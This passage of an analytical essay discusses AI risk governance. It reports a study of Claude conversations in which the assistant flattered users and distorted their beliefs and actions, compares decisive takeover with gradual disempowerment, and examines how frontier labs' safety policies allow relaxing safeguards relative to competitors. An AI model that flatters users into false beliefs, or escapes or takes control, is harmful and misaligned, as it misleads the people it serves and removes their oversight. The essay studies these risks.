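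Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of a distorted action in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

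The potential for AI conversations to disempower users seemed to grow over time. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential became more common across more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the trend.

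Other changes might explain the upward trend. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, people would also have complained about them less, so troubling conversations would have made up more of the sample. Signs of actual harm increased in summer 2025 but fell again by the end of the period. Even a real upward trend could reverse if people resisted it, as Jedlička expects them to resist gradual disempowerment.

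Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They gave lower ratings than usual when there were signs that their actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. This fits the part of Davidson's story in which customers gradually lead AI companies to stop offering unwelcome truths.

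But companies don't have to follow their customers' ratings. Anthropic reports that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Developers train AI assistants using models that score possible responses by how much people should prefer them. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of these scoring models and found that choosing the highest-scoring responses didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

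Whether these harms accumulate depends on how long they last. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If each of those misled a different person and the effect lasted a week, about 530,000 people would be under a false impression at any one time. If the effect lasted ten years instead, the number would eventually reach about 280 million. The study doesn't show which duration is closer to the truth, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time.

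They also had no comparison with what people would have believed without Claude, and friends, horoscopes and search engines can confirm mistaken beliefs too. The data came from one company's consumer service, so rates could be quite different elsewhere.

Harm to individuals is also different from a loss of collective power. A man whom Claude has misled about his girlfriend can still vote, strike and earn a wage. People could also understand their situation well but have no influence because AI had taken their jobs. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of what they measured, but they suggest a link between the two. If people who work with AI outcompete people who don't, and their work reflects their own values less, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. That hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require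 evidence from workplaces.

### How steady progress can produce sudden abilities

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of AI capability. From September 2024 to the summer of 2026, the highest score rose by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 at the start of that period, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about seven points above the earlier trend.

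Progress on the ARC-AGI-3 test was much less steady. The test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8% on the standard setup, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's next major model, in September. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%.

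Steady improvement can cause a jump like this when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose a task has 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. The second improvement in accuracy is smaller than the first, but it raises the success rate by 53 percentage points, while the first raises it by only seven.

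ARC Prize noticed a different pattern that could also produce jumps. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they solved. If many games in a test require a similar level of understanding, a model that reaches that level could start solving most of them at once.

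A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. On the model's low-effort setting, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98%. A developer could therefore cause a sudden jump in ability by giving an existing model a better memory, without training a new one.

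Whether progress looks steady can also depend on the scale. In another analysis, Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete half the time, to make progress look roughly linear. If that length doubled every six months, it would grow from one hour to sixteen hours in two years, but its logarithm would rise in a straight line.

### Why neither curve is a curve of risk

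Epoch AI's index summarises performance on tests, but the risk from AI also depends on what goals a system has, what its developers let it do and how well people can defend themselves. A rise of 14 points therefore doesn't mean that AI has become a fixed amount more dangerous. A company could improve its security while raising its model's score, or it could increase the risk without changing the score by giving the same model control of a power station.

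ARC-AGI-3 is even less like a takeover. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations, and nobody in them is trying to stop the player. The risk curves that illustrate how one developer's step might matter depend on an invented danger level, and scores on either test can't be used to find the real one.

Still, a takeover would presumably require a long series of steps, most of which would have to succeed. The arithmetic of the 50-step task suggests that an AI system's chance of succeeding could rise very quickly after years of barely changing. A smooth index or a model's past failure at a dangerous task should therefore give developers little reassurance.

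Abilities that appear suddenly favour the decisive account less clearly than they seem to, because gradual disempowerment could also come in jumps as one occupation after another becomes easy to automate. A company may keep its accountants until AI can do nearly the whole job, then replace most of them within a year.

The leading developer's lead over its rivals is more relevant to a decisive takeover. On Epoch AI's index, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than one point apart in July 2026, which is under a month of progress at the earlier rate and well within the margin of error. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 that month, a level OpenAI had first passed a little over four months earlier. This is some evidence that no developer has pulled far ahead so far. But a company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, and a lead of a few months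 would matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

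## Should each step be judged alone or together with everyone else's?

Nobody can yet tell which account is right, so a government might want a rule that is cautious about both. The obvious candidate is a precautionary principle, which says roughly that decision-makers shouldn't choose a policy with a significant chance of doing very serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. Countries at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread version, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

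But "one activity" could mean a company's next release, everything the company will release this decade, or the work of the whole industry. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, examined why this choice matters, and Vredenburgh applies her argument to AI.

### A rule that permits every step

Suppose a rule forbids anything that adds at least one percentage point to the probability of human extinction. A company plans 100 releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing extinction. The rule permits each release on its own but forbids the full series, which carries a 9.5% risk. The principle gives us no way to choose between these verdicts. Vredenburgh adds that we can't settle the matter by doing what both verdicts support, because they support opposite actions. Applied to one release at a time, the principle may even favour going ahead, since the added risk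 is tiny and the benefits to medicine or public services could be large.

Removing the one-point cut-off would avoid the conflict, but *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains why a rule needs some exception of this kind. Without one, any increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit, even if both the increase and the resulting risk were tiny. A hospital couldn't use AI to read X-rays if somebody could describe a one-in-a-trillion chance of its leading to disaster. The paper also proves that each of the two exceptions it considers violates a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy.

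The problem arises on both accounts. If the danger is a takeover, each slightly more advanced system adds a little to its probability. Severity can also add up if the danger is accumulating harm. A failure is a local nuisance when one hospital relies on AI for its scheduling, but thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on connected systems can all fail together. A rule that applies only to catastrophes would have permitted each of these installations.

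Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to constrain a person's choices over time, but she sees two reasons why people may fail to follow it. First, the limit is usually vague. Nobody can say exactly how many releases are too many, so the next one never seems to make the difference. Second, people ignore risks they have already survived.

For example, a company might decide to accept a total risk of 5%, which would allow it 51 of the releases described above. After 51 releases without a disaster, the next one is no more dangerous than the first, so the company might see no reason to stop. If it accepts that reasoning, it will have the same reason to continue after 500 releases.

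This temptation is harder to argue against on the decisive account. If each release either causes a takeover at once or turns out to be safe, the risks the company has survived are over. Its best reason to stop is that it set the limit in advance to protect itself from this argument. On the accumulative account, earlier releases may still be doing damage. It makes sense to count them because a society that has lost 50 units of resilience has less left to withstand the next release.

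A company could avoid the cut-off by weighing every risk, however small, against the benefit, as Kagan does in his chicken example. It would then reject all 100 releases if each did more expected harm than good. This works for one company's successive steps, but not always for several companies acting at once. Every developer calculated its own effect correctly, including the third, which added only 2.88 percentage points to a risk of over 86%.

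Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put more hope in an accident that would frighten people into banning dangerous AI. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who left the rules loose to allow such an accident would be using the victims as a mere means to save others. A regulator who loosened the rules only to promote economic growth would avoid that objection but would be relying on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to prompt a ban but not bad enough to end civilisation.

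### What companies' policies allow

AI companies face the same choice of scope when they write their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a marginal risk is always relative to a baseline. The baseline might be what people could do without AI, with the models of 2023, or with a competitor's model. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons could add a lot of risk compared with the models of 2023 but hardly any compared with a similar model that a rival released last week.

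By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors.

The clearest provision is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

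The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a particular threat would not occur without it. Read literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models in the same week and neither would be critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

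Anthropic had a provision similar to OpenAI's until February 2026, when it replaced the provision and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

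Under this policy, Anthropic can still cite its small marginal risk as a reason to go ahead when AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. If it does, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This is better than reporting only the marginal figure, because readers can then judge the decision by either measure.

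Anthropic promises to delay its work, if necessary, when it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model. It makes the same promise when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, where marginal reasoning is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't commit to it.

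It is also debatable whether these promises already apply. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks the second condition has probably been met (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could dispute her conclusion without rejecting METR's evidence.

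### Would a weaker safeguard change nothing?

A developer has sensible reasons to compare itself with rivals. If a terrorist can already get working instructions from another company's model, the developer might spend months improving its own safeguards and stop nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all six of those companies, adds that a developer with fixed standards could fall behind less careful ones. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because nobody has good data on how often AI causes a catastrophe.

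Similar reasoning occasionally appears in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Even in the terrorist example, weaker safeguards make a difference if some attackers don't know about the rival's model or can't easily switch to it. Suppose a company is thinking of relaxing the safeguards on its model, which is more famous than the rival's. If 70 of 100 would-be attackers know about the rival's model and the other 30 know only the famous one, relaxing the safeguards raises the number who can get help from 70 to 100. Attackers may also be able to do more with two unguarded models than with one, if the models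 are good at different things.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, regardless of what another company's chatbot tells other people. The argument also fails for loss of control if each system could escape independently, because when independent risks are small, the combined risk is almost equal to their sum.

A company also has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, which is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether even its own model had crossed one of its thresholds, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Rivals often keep their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure may be too quick to believe they are weak.

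OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the other developer limits the damage only slightly. Suppose five companies' safeguards all score 80 out of 100, and one company cuts its score to 30. If the other four follow a rule like OpenAI's and judge that the rule's other conditions are met, they can go down to 31. The average score then falls from 80 to about 31, even though none of the four is the least careful company.

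Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic justified such provisions in their policies by arguing that stricter safeguards would do little to reduce the total risk. One could instead defend the provisions as a deterrent, since a company gains less by cutting corners if its rivals will soon do the same.

### Small steps and other people's recklessness

A company can always keep the risk of its next step below a fixed limit by making the step smaller, but the total risk still grows. In the frontier model, where the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, a leader that has safely reached 60 faces a 12.5% risk of disaster if it moves to 65. If a regulator forbids any step with a risk of at least 5%, the leader can move one unit at a time instead. Its first step has a risk of 2.5%, and the rule doesn't stop it until it reaches 80. Judged from 60, the total risk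 of moving to 80 is 50%. With half-unit steps, the leader could go on to 90, for a total risk of 75%.

Smaller steps can be safer if developers learn something from each one and are willing to stop, but in this example they learn only that disaster hasn't happened yet. The regulator could instead limit how much risk a company adds in a month or a year, so that the company would gain nothing by dividing up its steps.

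Even then, the limit would have to depend on the number of companies. If ten companies each add an independent 1% risk every month, together they add nearly 10% a month. Over a year, the risk would be about 11% from one such company and about 70% from all ten. To keep the industry's total at 1% a month, each company could add only about 0.1%, and that figure would have to fall whenever another company joined. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of gradual increase "risk creep", and accepts that many models could together create a large risk even if none crosses a threshold alone.

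A company can't justify adding to this risk by arguing that its rivals would create most of it anyway. Similarly, a virus laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month can't excuse its poor security by pointing to an equally careless laboratory nearby. One such laboratory would carry a risk of about 11% over a year and two would carry about 21%, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first.

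The excuse is harder to dismiss when more people contributed to the harm than were needed to cause it. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise the worker would have a claim against nobody. The law doesn't settle the moral question, but this result seems right, since each owner's excuse holds only because other owners also failed to protect the worker.

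People sometimes have a good excuse for doing what everyone else does, because it reduces the danger. A driver who keeps up with speeding traffic, for example, may be safer than one who drives much more slowly. But a company that copies its rivals' weak safeguards can claim at most that it isn't adding to the danger, and only if it takes its rivals' behaviour as fixed. The rivals may be treating the company's behaviour as fixed too, when all of them could be negotiating a higher standard.

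### Can developers claim to improve the odds?

Many people who work at AI companies would say that this criticism misses their argument, which is that a careful developer can reduce the total risk, not that the risk it adds is acceptably small. If they are right, their marginal risk is negative, and adding up everyone's contributions wouldn't count against them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a version of this view, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and gives other companies a reason to adopt them. When a safety practice attracts new recruits, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it.

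Mowshowitz likes this effect but doesn't think it justifies the strategy. Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. This last point is strong, because a company doesn't obviously need the most capable model to influence its rivals' hiring.

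There is some evidence that leading AI companies will slow down for safety without waiting for a law. In late November 2026, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. But Amodei also said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company can accept a six-week delay much more easily than it can accept falling a year behind.

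The claim to improve the odds also fits badly with provisions for relaxing safeguards. If a developer justifies its existence by being more careful than its rivals, each move toward their standards weakens that justification. It might still do some good by staying slightly more careful, but it would have to show that this small difference outweighed the extra competition it created.

### Limits on capability

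If the danger is a takeover by the most capable system, it makes sense to limit how capable any system can be. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. For the first, they would focus on whether people can monitor what the system is doing, because that has become harder as models have improved.

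A limit on capability avoids much of Thoma's problem because it applies to the level a developer reaches rather than to each step. If nobody in the frontier model may go beyond 70, a leader at 60 can add at most a 25% risk, however many steps it takes. A regulator also doesn't have to add up everyone's contributions, since only the most capable system matters in that model.

The limit has to hold, though. If the industry raised it by one unit after every year without a disaster, developers would again be taking small steps that each looked reasonable. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards would prevent this, provided that developers could fail the test and somebody had the power to stop them.

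They would also need a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed score.

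A limit on perplexity alone would leave a large gap, however, because a model can get much better at running a business or breaking into a network without getting better at predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning, for example, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, can produce such gains, and a company that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to pursue them. Adding other evaluations would help, but the companies would then have to agree on how much weight to give each one.

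Amodei's proposals, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's, depend less on one number. He wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and that lets regulators block the work if the risk is unacceptable. The law would also control the pace of development and limit the use of AI to improve AI. Regulators would still have to decide whether to judge each model's risk alone or together with the risk from everyone else's models.

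### Limits on the total

A capability limit would do much less to prevent accumulating harm, because ten thousand permitted systems might together do far more damage than one forbidden system. Vredenburgh makes the related point that even if technical barriers stopped AI from becoming more powerful, organisations could go on installing the systems they already had, and society could go on becoming more fragile.

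Here the natural rule is a limit on the total, with a share for each developer. Suppose that society can withstand 80 units of erosion, and that half of any erosion disappears every ten years. If all developers together add five units at the start of each year, the total will level off at about 75, below the threshold. If they add six, it will pass 80 in the 33rd year. With ten equal developers, each would add 0.5 units a year in the first case and 0.6 in the second, and none would notice anything wrong by looking only at its own products.

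A government could set the allowance at five units a year and divide it among the developers, or let them trade shares as companies trade permits to pollute. But nobody can measure these units. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but there is no agreed way to compare a thousand cases of fraud with a slight loss of trust in the courts. Dividing the total would also be difficult, because no single developer is clearly responsible for harms that compound.

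Monitoring is more practical for now. Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk need different governance, and her regularly updated thresholds for social harms could be the basis for a tiered system. For instance, if AI-assisted fraud passed a first threshold, regulators might require every developer to report how criminals were using its models. At a second, they might restrict voice-cloning tools, and at a third, suspend new releases of those tools until the losses fell. The stress tests Vredenburgh recommends would help with damage that has no visible victims yet, such as hospitals' dependence on a single supplier.

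These thresholds would be partly arbitrary, but that could be an advantage. Driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly 51 kilometres an hour, but a speed limit of 50 tells drivers when to stop accelerating. A published limit on fraud losses would likewise give regulators a definite point at which to act. Without one, Thoma fears, no single release might ever seem important enough to stop.
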